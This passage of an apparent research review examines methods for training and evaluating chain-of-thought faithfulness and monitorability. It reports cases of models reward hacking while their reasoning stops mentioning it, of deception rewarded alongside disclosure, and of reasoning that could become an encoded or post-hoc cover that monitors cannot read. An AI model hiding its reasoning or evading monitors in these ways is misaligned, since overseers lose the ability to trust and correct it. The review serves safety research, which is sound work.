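This reward encourages a model to act on an influence as well as to be honest about it. When a model has an incentive to deceive, it scores 4 if it deceives and explains why, but 0 if it ignores the incentive.

In one published case, the model plays a product manager whose VPN app is advertised as protecting privacy but collects user data. According to the prompt, the app may get fewer downloads if its description doesn't stress privacy. The original model generates reasoning that rejects deception, but its answer still promotes privacy. After reinforcement learning, its reasoning includes the claim that the instruction "overrides the ethical implications of the deception", and its answer still promotes privacy. The model is no less deceptive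 than before, but it is easier to monitor, because three monitors now detect the prompt's influence in every sample.

The third method, on-policy self-distillation, gives feedback on each word. The model in training writes a chain, and the frozen copy computes the probability of each possible next token twice, with and without the private instructions. The model learns to match a mixture of the two:

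$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha)\, q_{\text{public}} + \alpha\, q_{\text{private}}.$$

Suppose the next word could be "professor", and the frozen copy gives it a probability of 0.02 without the instructions and 0.40 with them (both numbers are invented). With α = 0.5 the target is 0.21, so training makes the model more likely to mention the professor there. Training puts extra weight on tokens where the instructions make a large difference, and it skips the answer's tokens. Nobody rates the model's chains, so this method comes closest of the three to having no external verifier. It still relies on outside help from the instructions, which specify what a chain should disclose.

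Fu and colleagues tested the methods on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark, using three monitors. The score, out of 100, is TNR₁ times the corrected detection rate that Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025 and Xiong and colleagues also used. The table shows the average score across the monitors.

| Model | Score before | Gain from imitation | Gain from reinforcement learning | Gain from self-distillation |
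|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 45.7 | 13.6 | 20.0 | 7.3 |

The score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. A stricter version of the score, based on a lower bound on how many influenced answers the monitor catches, rose in 26 of the 27.

The changes varied a lot between tasks, and some scores fell considerably. For Qwen3.5-9B, imitation raised the deception score by more than 35 points with every monitor. That increase adds about 3 points to the average over twelve tasks, which accounts for the whole average gain, so the average of the other eleven barely changed. The benchmark's questions were new to the models, but they involved the same four kinds of influence as the training data. Fu and colleagues did not test models with instructions to conceal their reasoning.

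In 2025, MacDermott and colleagues tried the seemingly more direct approach of basing the reward on whether the monitor was right. Anwar and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggest this may be because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about how to change its chain. Imitation and self-distillation both provide that information, and Hase and Potts likewise found that rewriting chains worked faster than reinforcement learning against the same simulator. But this can't be the full explanation, because Mistral made its largest gains with a reward based on just two yes-or-no verdicts. Mistral also had the lowest starting score, so it had the most room to improve.

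### Filtering rewards with a probe

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a probe to discourage text that a model writes after it could already have answered correctly. They call such text "reasoning theater". Their method, ProFIL, begins with chains from the original model. A program interrupts each chain after every step and demands an answer. If F is the answer the model gives when interrupted, the commitment point is the first step after which that answer is correct:

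$$c = \min\{\,t : F(P, C_{1:t}) = A^{+}\}.$$

Every later step counts as theater. The probe learns to recognise these steps from the activations of a frozen copy of the model, and then stays fixed. During GRPO, the frozen copy reads each response that the model in training has written, and the probe gives it an average theater score, p̄ᵢ. The program keeps only responses that score below a threshold τ:

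$$\tilde r_i = \mathbf{1}[\bar p_i < \tau]\; r_i, \qquad \text{adv}_i = \mathbf{1}[\bar p_i < \tau]\; \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)}{\text{std}(\tilde r)}.$$

For example, suppose three of four responses are right and the probe flags one of the right ones. The filtered rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two unflagged right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong one gets −1. The flagged response gets an advantage of 0, so training neither encourages nor directly discourages it.

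The probe is an external verifier that is easy to build, since its labels come from the model's own interrupted answers and an answer checker. Using a frozen copy of the model keeps the standard stable, but the probe then gets information about the model being trained only through its text. It therefore cannot detect reasoning that the model does internally and leaves out of the text.

The table compares ordinary GRPO with ProFIL. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems, and the tool-use test requires a model to choose the right tool and inputs.

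| Test | Theater, GRPO (%) | Theater, ProFIL (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, ProFIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Tool use | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% reduction was from three chains in 500 to none. LiveCodeBench is the only test with a large, clear reduction. Their headline accuracy figures for that test are peaks during training, with ProFIL ahead 37% to 30%. At the end of training, ProFIL was slightly behind, as the table shows.

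The same probe filtered the rewards and measured the result, so a model could have learned to lower the probe's score without writing less padding. Two other checks make this less likely. GPT-4.1, without seeing the probe's scores, rated 49% of the LiveCodeBench chains faithful after ordinary GRPO and 73% after ProFIL. A judge that compared pairs of responses found more padding in the GRPO response 71% of the time on GSM8K and 72% on tool use, but only 57% on LiveCodeBench, where the probe had measured the biggest improvement. Penalising length alone made the chains shorter but raised the LiveCodeBench theater rate to 37.4%.

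By definition, a chain that never reaches the right answer has no commitment point, so none of it can count as theater. A model could therefore look more faithful by solving fewer problems. ProFIL's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell too little to explain the 19-point drop in theater, but the definition may help explain why, under ordinary GRPO, responses with high theater scores were right about 33% of the time and those with low scores about 9%. Parekh and Goyal call theater a "confidence ritual" because of this gap, but the labels used to train the probe already tied theater to correct answers.

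They distinguish this temporal kind of faithfulness from the causal kind. Removing padding doesn't make the answer depend on the remaining steps. A model that could answer correctly before writing anything could pass the filter with one short justification. The filter can also discourage useful work, because it counts checking a correct result as theater. It doesn't penalize correcting a mistake, since that happens before the first correct answer.

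It isn't clear how far the change in behaviour carries over to other kinds of problems. A probe trained on GSM8K also detected less theater in ProFIL's LiveCodeBench responses, so the probe's signal is not specific to school mathematics. But the trained models were tested only on new problems of the kind they had trained on.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In all these methods, the outside help encourages disclosure or removes padding, but penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can make it disclose less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts extended to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while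 solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough estimate, if the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The drop in hacking-related language therefore greatly overstates any improvement in behaviour, and someone who tracked only that language would have concluded that the penalty was working.

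Google examined a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so reinforcement learning in general is unlikely to have caused the fall. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier shown that a model penalized by a monitor can keep cheating while its chain of thought shows less evidence of it.

### When the rewards conflict

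Whether rewarding a model's reasoning is dangerous depends on how that reward relates to the reward on its answer. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish rewards that are aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. The two rewards are aligned when an honest description helps to earn both, and orthogonal when meeting the criteria for the reasoning reward doesn't affect the answer reward. They conflict when some behaviour raises the answer reward but any chain of thought that describes it lowers the reasoning reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Kaufmann and colleagues' work as evidence that conflict can obscure a model's reasoning.

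Google's run looks like a case of conflict, because the model still earned reward for shortcuts but lost reward for mentioning them. So does the experiment by Anwar's team in which cheating earned reward and a reward for satisfying the monitor made the concealment worse. Rewarding a monitor for *correct* verdicts avoids this conflict, because a model that cheats openly can earn both rewards. That may be why MacDermott and colleagues' approach is known more for small gains than for harm.

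Verbalization fine-tuning avoids the conflict in another way, by training the chain of thought before reinforcement learning starts. During reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for following the cue whether or not it admits doing so. Developers could still bring the conflict back by using the admissions to punish the model. Turpin and colleagues advise against this and suggest using the admissions to find and fix flaws in the reward, or to reject individual responses when the model is in use.

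Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning is aligned by design, because the model earns the highest reward only when it both shows the behaviour and discloses it. The training therefore also rewards behaviour that nobody wants, such as deception. If developers added it to ordinary training that rewards honest answers, the two rewards would favour different answers, although neither would give the model a reason to hide its motives.

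On easy problems, ProFIL's filter barely affects the answer reward, because text written after the solution contributes nothing. On harder problems, a model may benefit from checking its work, and the filter would then compete with the answer reward. The slightly lower final accuracy on LiveCodeBench is compatible with this, but the difference is only four problems out of 131.

### With no monitor to evade

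Methods without a judge may avoid this risk. Anwar and colleagues point out that their information reward gives the model no particular monitor to evade. It also rewards informative chains of thought regardless of the output, so a model that openly describes its cheating can still earn the reward, and the conflict in Google's run need not arise.

But rewarding outputs alone, without a monitor, can also produce uninformative reasoning. Yan and Hewitt tested this with three tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions. In the first, the model was told to keep its response within a word limit but was rewarded for longer responses. In the second, it was told to score two responses that people had rated equally, and was rewarded for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it was told to write working code but was rewarded for programs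 that passed some tests and failed others. For each task, they also trained a control model on a reward that matched the instructions. Both models saw the same prompts, so a monitor could not succeed by looking for a cue in the prompt.

Across the three trained models, at least 93% of responses to the first two tasks ended up following the flawed reward, as did 59% to 67% on code. The monitor flagged only 18% of these responses on average. Most of the chains discussed the task as the prompt described it, and some shrank to very little reasoning. Yu and colleagues saw reasoning shrink in a similar way on some of their puzzles, also without rewarding the chain.

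The model need not have hidden anything to produce these results. The prompt contained no information about the real reward, and training could change the outputs without making the chain of thought explain them. Yan and Hewitt describe the result as degraded monitorability, but the scores were low throughout training, so there may have been little monitorability to degrade. The rewards were also unusually perverse. An ordinary flawed reward often agrees with the intended task, and it's unclear whether training on one would make the chains more or less informative than they were here.

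Their remedy, reward description training, is to train the model on prompts that include a description of what the reward favours. To get the description, they collect responses that earned different rewards over a training run and ask a language model to guess what the reward favours. They keep the guess that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the chains of thought began to discuss the reward openly. One chain on the coding task included "We need to produce buggy solution".

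The method needs a second model to propose descriptions, but the reward determines which are selected. Nobody has to know the hack in advance or judge whether a reasoning chain is honest. The method's main weakness is that the description, whatever openness it adds, also shows the model how to earn the flawed reward.

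## How to tell whether the training worked

Showing that the training worked usually requires a judge of the reasoning, even though the training objective may not. Anwar and colleagues, for example, trained with an information reward that used no labels or monitor, then used monitors, a judge model and a probe to show that the chains of thought had improved. The table shows what the main training studies used at each stage.

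| Method | Judge of the reasoning in training | What the evaluation relied on |
|---|---|---|
| CoT Gradient (Jia and colleagues) | None | Planted hints, hidden tests, word matching, judge models, a reference model |
| Information reward (Anwar and colleagues) | None | Monitors, a judge model, a probe, hidden tests |
| Markovian training (Viteri and colleagues) | None | Correct answers, three other models' predictions |
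| CRoS (Yu, Chen and colleagues) | None | Planted hints, a judge model |
| FRIT (Swaroop and colleagues) | None | Facts rewritten by a model, a model that compares answers |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training (Hase and Potts) | Simulator | Monitors, simulators, unfamiliar cues |
| ProFIL (Parekh and Goyal) | Probe | The same probe, judge models |
| Reinforcement learning for disclosure (Fu and colleagues) | Judge model | Three monitors, a model that checked some outcomes |

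A judge does less harm in evaluation than in training, because the model isn't rewarded for satisfying it. But the judge's mistakes still affect the result, and a test may not measure what its users think it does.

### Must a faithful chain mention the hint?

Hint tests count a chain of thought as unfaithful if a hint changed the model's answer and the chain omits this. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across a network into a few sentences, so it can leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

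The researchers first reproduced the usual result. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning chain failed the test at least 80% of the time, across three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. They then ran other tests on the chains that had failed. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Another test makes the model unlearn one reasoning step and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed this answer when unlearned.

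The unlearning result is weaker than it looks. The test works only on questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, and those are the questions where it least needed one. A pass suggests that the answer draws on knowledge related to the step, but the model could use that knowledge without using the written step.

A better argument comes from separating the hint's two routes to the answer. Let P_h be the prompt with the hint, C_h the chain written in response to it, and A_h the hinted answer. P and C are the prompt and chain without the hint. Then

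$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(A_h \mid P_h, C) - p(A_h \mid P, C)\big],$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(A_h \mid P, C_h) - p(A_h \mid P, C)\big].$$

As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 when the prompt has no hint and the chain was written without one. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the chain raises the probability to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Keeping the original prompt but swapping in the chain written with the hint raises it to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every small model and set of questions, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was metadata that gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares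 marked the answers.

This shows that a hint can influence the answer through the chain even when the chain doesn't mention the hint, as in the temple-mound question. However, it is evidence only that the answer depends on the chain. A reader still cannot tell from the chain that the hint produced the argument, so the chain meets only half of this report's definition of faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often mention the hint if they are sampled more times. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 chains, the estimate reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the other hints, it hardly rose as chains were added.

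They take the different curves as a sign that compression causes some omissions. But the chance of at least one mention can never fall as k grows. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 10% of its chains would have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains, while one that did so in 0.1% would have only a 1.6% chance. Different base rates could therefore produce both steep and flat curves. A monitor also normally sees only the one chain that led to the answer.

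Young (2026) argues in *Lie to Me* that hint tests matter for safety, because monitoring a chain gives a false sense of security if the chain leaves out something that influenced the answer. For someone who relies on the chain, it makes little difference whether the omission is called unfaithful or incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava partly agree, calling the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "faithful", but it matters for training because a model can pass a hint test and fail a test of dependence, or the reverse.

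Hint tests also depend heavily on the judge. Zaman and Srivastava's judge model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the chains it counted as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. Agreement can still be high because few chains mention the hint. Their results held when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

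Young reports that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 cases. On hints that appealed to sycophancy, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A training gain of a few points could therefore be smaller than the effect of changing the classifier. Results also depend on the type of hint. Young cites a finding by Cornish and Rogers that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

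### Checking measures that need no hint

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task. For sufficiency, they use an outside model's uncertainty about the answer after it reads the chain. For completeness and necessity, they have two kinds of measure. One hides the prompt or the chain with an attention mask and records how far the answer probabilities move. The other uses gradients. If g_t is how strongly a tiny change to the internal representation of token t would affect the model's loss on the answer, then

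$$\text{prompt share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{chain share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t},$$

where the lower sums run over the prompt, chain and answer. A faithful chain should have a low prompt share and a high chain share.

To check the measures, the team took science questions on which a hint had changed the answer, and had four large language models judge whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but as less faithful on the masking measure of necessity.

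The reversal may occur because the mask hides the chain but leaves the hint in the prompt. A model that openly defers to a professor may give the same answer when it can see only the professor's opinion, so masking the chain would change little. Separately, in a model trained to repair code, the masking measure of completeness varied erratically with how certain the model was of its answer, while the gradient version changed more smoothly.

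Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients, but a comparison of two models is weak support for that choice. The differences on each measure were statistically significant across questions, but they may not be due to faithfulness, because the models also differ in size and training, and perhaps in chain length. A longer chain can raise the chain share, which is a sum over tokens, even if no single token matters more. The check also compares measures of dependence with a judgement about disclosure, and Zaman and Srivastava's results show that the two can disagree.

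### How many caused answers does a monitor catch?

A hint test has another problem when the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. The corrected detection rate from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which several of the training studies use, allows for this, but Fu and colleagues proved that it gives only the best-case value of the quantity that matters. They call that quantity *causal recall*. Of the answers that the hint caused, it is the share that the monitor detects.

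Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the target answer with and without the cue, and let d be the share of target answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, which is the smallest share of those answers that the cue could have caused,

$$\max\!\left(0, \frac{d + R - 1}{R}\right) \;\le\; \text{causal recall} \;\le\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{d}{R}\right).$$

Suppose the target answer occurs in 50 of every 100 responses with the cue and 20 of every 100 without it, and the monitor flags 30 of those 50. If the cue never prevents a target answer, it caused 30 of the 50, and the other 20 would have occurred anyway. At best, the monitor flags exactly the 30 caused answers, so its recall is 1. At worst, it flags all 20 that would have occurred anyway and only 10 of the caused ones, so its recall is one third. More samples would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe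 what the same response would have been without the cue.

The range of possible recall shrinks to a single value when the model never gives the target answer without the cue. If the model gives that answer 45% of the time without the cue and 50% with it, a detection rate of 60% is consistent with any recall from 0 to 1. Evaluations are therefore more informative when the cue points to an answer that the model would rarely choose without it.

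Fu and colleagues report two monitorability scores, an upper and a lower. With GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, self-distillation raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper score by 12.45 points on logic questions with answer cues but reduced its lower score by 6.22. Reporting only the upper score would make the training look like a clear success.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Before training, the model never gives the target answer without the cue and the monitor flags 70% of answers, so both bounds are 0.7. After training, the rates are those in the worked example. The lower bound falls to one third, but the upper bound rises to 1 even though the monitor flags fewer answers.

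The two scores also allow a stricter test than whether each one rose. If the lower score after training is above the upper score before it, monitorability must have improved, sampling error aside. Of the 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, 14 pass this test. The clearest case is Mistral after reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, where the score was at most 45.8 before training and at least 61.6 afterwards. For Qwen3.5-9B, only 3 of 9 combinations pass.

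Sampling error matters here because Fu and colleagues sampled eight responses with the cue and eight without it in each run, and kept only cases where the target answer was more common with the cue. If a cue had no effect and the target answer occurred half the time, the case would still pass this filter for a given model about 40% of the time. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method that uses cross-fitting to reduce the effect of such noisy cases. Cross-fitting generally means selecting cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another.

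### Can a judge see which steps matter?

Several of the evaluations in the table ask a judge model to rate the reasoning from its text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text shows which steps matter. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its chain, let it finish, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in that rate:

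$$\text{importance}_t = v_t - v_{t-1},$$

where v_t is the rate after step t. As in Anwar and colleagues' test on ethical dilemmas, a step is *consequential* if it very probably changes the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the rate did not change when the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. The rate rose from about 52% to 94% when the model later wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, because this led it to find a wrong sign. The two sentences are so similar that a reader would have little reason to think only one mattered.

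Judge models did poorly at finding consequential steps, which made up about 2% of the steps in the main test. The best one scored a ninth of the ceiling set by measurement noise. Training a model for the task helped, but unevenly. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on chains that ended in a wrong answer, where the ceiling was about 0.6, but at most 0.10 on chains that ended in a correct answer, where the ceiling was at least 0.51. Larger trained models did little better than small ones, which suggests that much of the information they lacked is not in the text.

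On 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's chains contained at least one step that shifted the answer, but only 15% did when the model was given a cue. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, which left little room for any step to change the answer. A chain could therefore mention the cue and pass a hint test even if none of its steps shifted the answer.

The answer may still depend on the chain even when restarts from the beginning usually reach the same answer, because each restarted model writes out the rest of its reasoning and may work the answer out again. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance. This weakens their conclusion that larger models and longer reasoning help mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing, since a model that always works through the steps correctly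 would give the same result.

### Comparing stated and actual dependence

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure whether each step depends on the earlier steps that appear to support it. A language model reads the chain and draws a graph of which steps each later step needs. For step i, let S_i be those supporting steps and O_i the other earlier steps. With the answer counted as the last step,

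$$D_1 = \sum_i I(C_i; O_i \mid P, S_i), \qquad D_2 = \sum_i I(C_i; S_i \mid P), \qquad \text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

The other dimension is inefficiency, the share of total dependence that belongs to steps with no path to the answer. Suppose a model working on the triangle problem finds the hypotenuse, then the area, then the perimeter. Finding the perimeter requires the hypotenuse but not the area. If the area step helps predict what the model writes for the perimeter, that dependence counts as unfaithful. Any dependence of the area step on the hypotenuse step counts as inefficient, because the area isn't needed for the answer.

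The team tested the measure by giving Qwen3-30B private information that it was told not to acknowledge. When the prompt said that an expert endorsed the model's original answer, the unfaithfulness score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another, but the score for the whole chain did not rise. When the prompt supplied an outline of the reasoning, the whole-chain score did rise, most clearly on questions that require several facts, where it went from 26.0% to 32.8%. Telling the model to avoid redundant reasoning roughly halved its inefficiency score on the first set of mathematics problems. The scores therefore changed roughly where they should, which is a more specific check than ranking two models.

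The measure has two limits as a test of training. First, every term takes the prompt as given, so the measure misses any direct route from the prompt to the answer. If the answer came entirely from the prompt, the answer step would depend on no earlier step, and its score would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Second, the answer's measured unfaithfulness rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and tasks. Liu and colleagues treat this as a finding about reasoning, but it could also be partly an artefact, like the one Jia and colleagues found in their masking measure. If so, training that only made a model more confident would make it look more faithful.

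They also trained models to make each step predictable from its supporting steps alone. The table shows the percentage of whole-chain unfaithfulness for Qwen3-4B. Every trained version learned from the model's own correct responses, and the combined version also removed steps that did not lead to the answer.

| Training | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 22.1 |
| Correct responses only | 19.8 | 22.1 |
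| With the faithfulness term | 19.7 | 21.8 |
| Combined | 18.3 | 20.9 |

The standard errors are between 0.6 and 0.8, so the faithfulness term by itself made no clear difference. On MATH, even the combined version scored worse than the untrained model, though better than the model with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues call the gains relatively modest.

### Why training on a measure weakens it

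A faithfulness score can rise because the reasoning has become more faithful or because of other features that affect the score, such as length, confidence or a stock phrase. In models that were never trained on the score, these other features may vary little, so the score can be a fair guide. Training on the score rewards anything that raises it and strengthens whichever feature is easiest to change, so the same score is weaker evidence of faithfulness after training than before.

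*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a model scores a perfect 1 on the hint test, assuming that the model is deterministic and that a helper model correctly detects when an explanation credits the hint. The score counts only answers that the hint changed, so a system can reach 1 without explaining anything better if it stops giving such answers when their explanations don't credit the hint. That may well be desirable behaviour, but it means a perfect score doesn't show that the underlying model's explanations include the reasons for its answers.

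Training studies have milder versions of the problem. ProFIL used the same probe for training and measurement, and in verbalization fine-tuning, stock admissions were always right. Anwar and colleagues used a score to choose their limit on the trained model, and choosing settings this way has a similar but smaller effect.

A convincing test would use a measure that was not used to train the model or choose settings. It should include new kinds of influence, both helpful and misleading, because a model can learn to look for the cues used in training, even in new questions. It should also include cues that don't affect the answer, and penalize the model for saying that they did. The test needs to measure whether the answer depends on a cue as well as whether the model discloses that influence, and to compare the model with one that had the same training without the faithfulness objective.

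The monitor needs checking too. It should do better than always giving the most common verdict and better than a rule that sees only the answer. In one of Li and colleagues' studies, such a rule did as well as the monitor. In their security study, two people who had the same material as the jury of language models agreed moderately with each other (κ = 0.56), while the jury barely agreed with either (κ about 0.15). Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that blamed a memory error on null characters inside a string, although all the functions involved stop at the first null. With stricter instructions, the jury rejected almost everything.

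In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) use two indirect measures that don't require a monitor: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how much it can control what its chain of thought contains. A rise in either after training would be a warning sign, though the post describes both measures as imperfect.

Among the methods in the table that use no judge in training, CoT Gradient comes closest to passing such a test. In its third experiment, the model saw hints only during evaluation, and a comparison model was trained on the same problems. But all the hints were wrong, and the disclosure rates covered only responses that followed them, so the experiment could not show whether the model would also report a hint that made no difference to its answer.

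## What training without a verifier cannot settle

CoT Gradient and the information reward both improved some measures of a model's reasoning without using a judge. But even a better version of either might not produce fully faithful chains, because some facts about a chain of thought don't affect any score of this kind, so training on the score cannot settle them. How much this matters in practice depends on how much a model can work out without writing it down, which rose sharply in 2026.

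### Swapping the meanings of words

Suppose a model solves the triangle problem by writing that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, adding the three sides and answering 30. A second model swaps "13" and "17" throughout its chain, and reads them the swapped way when it answers. It writes that the hypotenuse is 17 cm but still answers 30. A reader might spot one odd number, but if the swap covered the whole vocabulary, nobody could follow the chain.

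In general, let σ be a rule that turns each possible chain into a different one, with no two chains turning into the same one. The relabelled model has

$$p_\sigma(\sigma(C) \mid P) = p(C \mid P), \qquad p_\sigma(A \mid P, \sigma(C)) = p(A \mid P, C).$$

Entropy and mutual information depend on the probabilities of outcomes, not on their labels, so relabelling leaves H(A|C), I(P;A|C) and I(A;C|P) unchanged. The relabelled model therefore earns the same information reward as the original. Its score from an answer checker is also the same, because its answers have not changed. Without an answer checker, the answers could also swap meanings without affecting the reward.

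Some tests that tamper with the chain have the same problem. LIFT rewards any drop in the answer's probability, and a relabelled model would also react to changes in its text. FRODO's counterfactual loss, however, pairs English reasoning with the answer it supports in English, so a model that read the words differently would get that answer wrong. But a larger language model wrote those chains, so the meanings came from outside the model being trained.

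The argument shows that a high score on the model's own probabilities is not evidence that a person can read the chain. Whether training will produce a private code depends on where training starts and what else is in the objective, so the argument does not show that it will.

### What holds words to their meanings

Pretraining on human language is the main reason to expect readable chains. A toy calculation shows how it helps. Let a model write in the swapped vocabulary a fraction q of the time and read in it a fraction r of the time, independently, and suppose it succeeds only when the two match:

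$$\text{success} = qr + (1-q)(1-r).$$

A model always succeeds if it writes and reads ordinary English (q = r = 0) or has completed the swap (q = r = 1). Between these points its success rate is lower, at 0.82 when q = r = 0.1 and 0.5 when q = r = 0.5. Training that improves a model in small steps would have to make it worse before it could complete the swap, so a model that starts in English will tend to keep using it. Words that the task does not otherwise need can change meaning more easily, because their new meanings cause no misunderstanding.

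Pretraining judges nothing while the model trains for faithfulness, so it is not an external verifier. It is still a great deal of outside help, because the model learns the ordinary senses of words from text that people wrote. But pretraining sets only the starting point. In the equation experiment by Anwar's team, one run in five moved to chains that the monitor could not read, and the information reward did nothing to reverse this.

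A penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model, applies throughout training. The frozen copy has not learned the swap, so it gives the relabelled chain a low probability, and the penalty rises even though every other score stays the same. The chi-squared constraint has a similar effect on reading because it limits how far the model's outputs after a given chain can move from the frozen copy's. Whether the copy counts as external is partly a matter of definition. It scores the text, which pretraining does not do, but only for familiarity, so a false reason in fluent English adds no extra penalty. Training needs a standard of meaning that the model cannot change, and the frozen copy supplies one.

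An outside reader is the most direct remedy and the clearest case of an external verifier. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* includes a bound that shows what such a reader adds. If q(A|P,C) is the monitor's own prediction of the output from the chain, its accuracy falls short of the best possible monitor's by at most √(2ε), where

$$\varepsilon \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,q(A \mid P, C))\big]}_{\text{information gap}} + \text{elicitation error}.$$

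The information gap measures how badly the monitor mispredicts the output from the chain. The elicitation error covers mistakes in judging the output, such as failing to recognise a cheat. Relabelling does not change the model's own probabilities, but it can make the information gap very large because the monitor still reads the words as ordinary English.

A model that monitors itself has no information gap, since then q = p. Anwar's team uses this to explain why Stickland and Korbak found that a model trained to write encoded reasoning was best monitored by itself. It also shows why self-monitoring cannot replace the outside reader in training, since a model that can always read its own private code would never penalize itself for using it. For present models, the team expects elicitation error to be the larger problem, because these models have limited ability to reason in code. Relabelling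 is therefore mostly a limit on what can be proved from the scores, and less a prediction of what models will do.

### Deciding first

A chain can be perfectly readable and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model picks an answer, D, while it reads the prompt. It then writes an argument for D that ends by stating it, and reads its answer off the text:

$$P \to D \to C \to A.$$

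As in the temple-mound case, the chain is sufficient and complete because it gives the answer, and necessary because changing the stated conclusion changes the answer. Yet the reasons in the chain played no part in choosing the answer. Markovian training deletes the prompt before the model answers, but this does not help because the model has already chosen its answer by then. The information reward does not detect this problem either, and Anwar's team notes that a chain written to explain an answer after the fact can also carry information about the output.

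Testing every step, not just the conclusion, would catch a model that ignored its own argument, but not one that built the argument backwards from the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case, from work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model made up a cosine of 0.8, which is 4/5, to arrive at 4. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked back from the hint to the 0.8. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6, a model that followed its own arithmetic would answer 3, so the step would count as necessary even though the model had chosen it to suit the answer.

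The difficulty is more general than this one case. Take a model that really works its way through a chain to an answer, and compare it with one that picks its answer first, with the same frequencies, and then writes one of the chains by which the first model would have reached that answer. The probability that the second model writes a given chain is

$$\sum_D p(D \mid P)\, p(C \mid P, D) = p(C \mid P),$$

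which is exactly the first model's probability. If the two also continue altered chains in the same way, every score computed from their text and probabilities will be identical. The difference lies in the internal computation, and finding it takes a probe or some other look inside the model.

### Would changed questions expose it?

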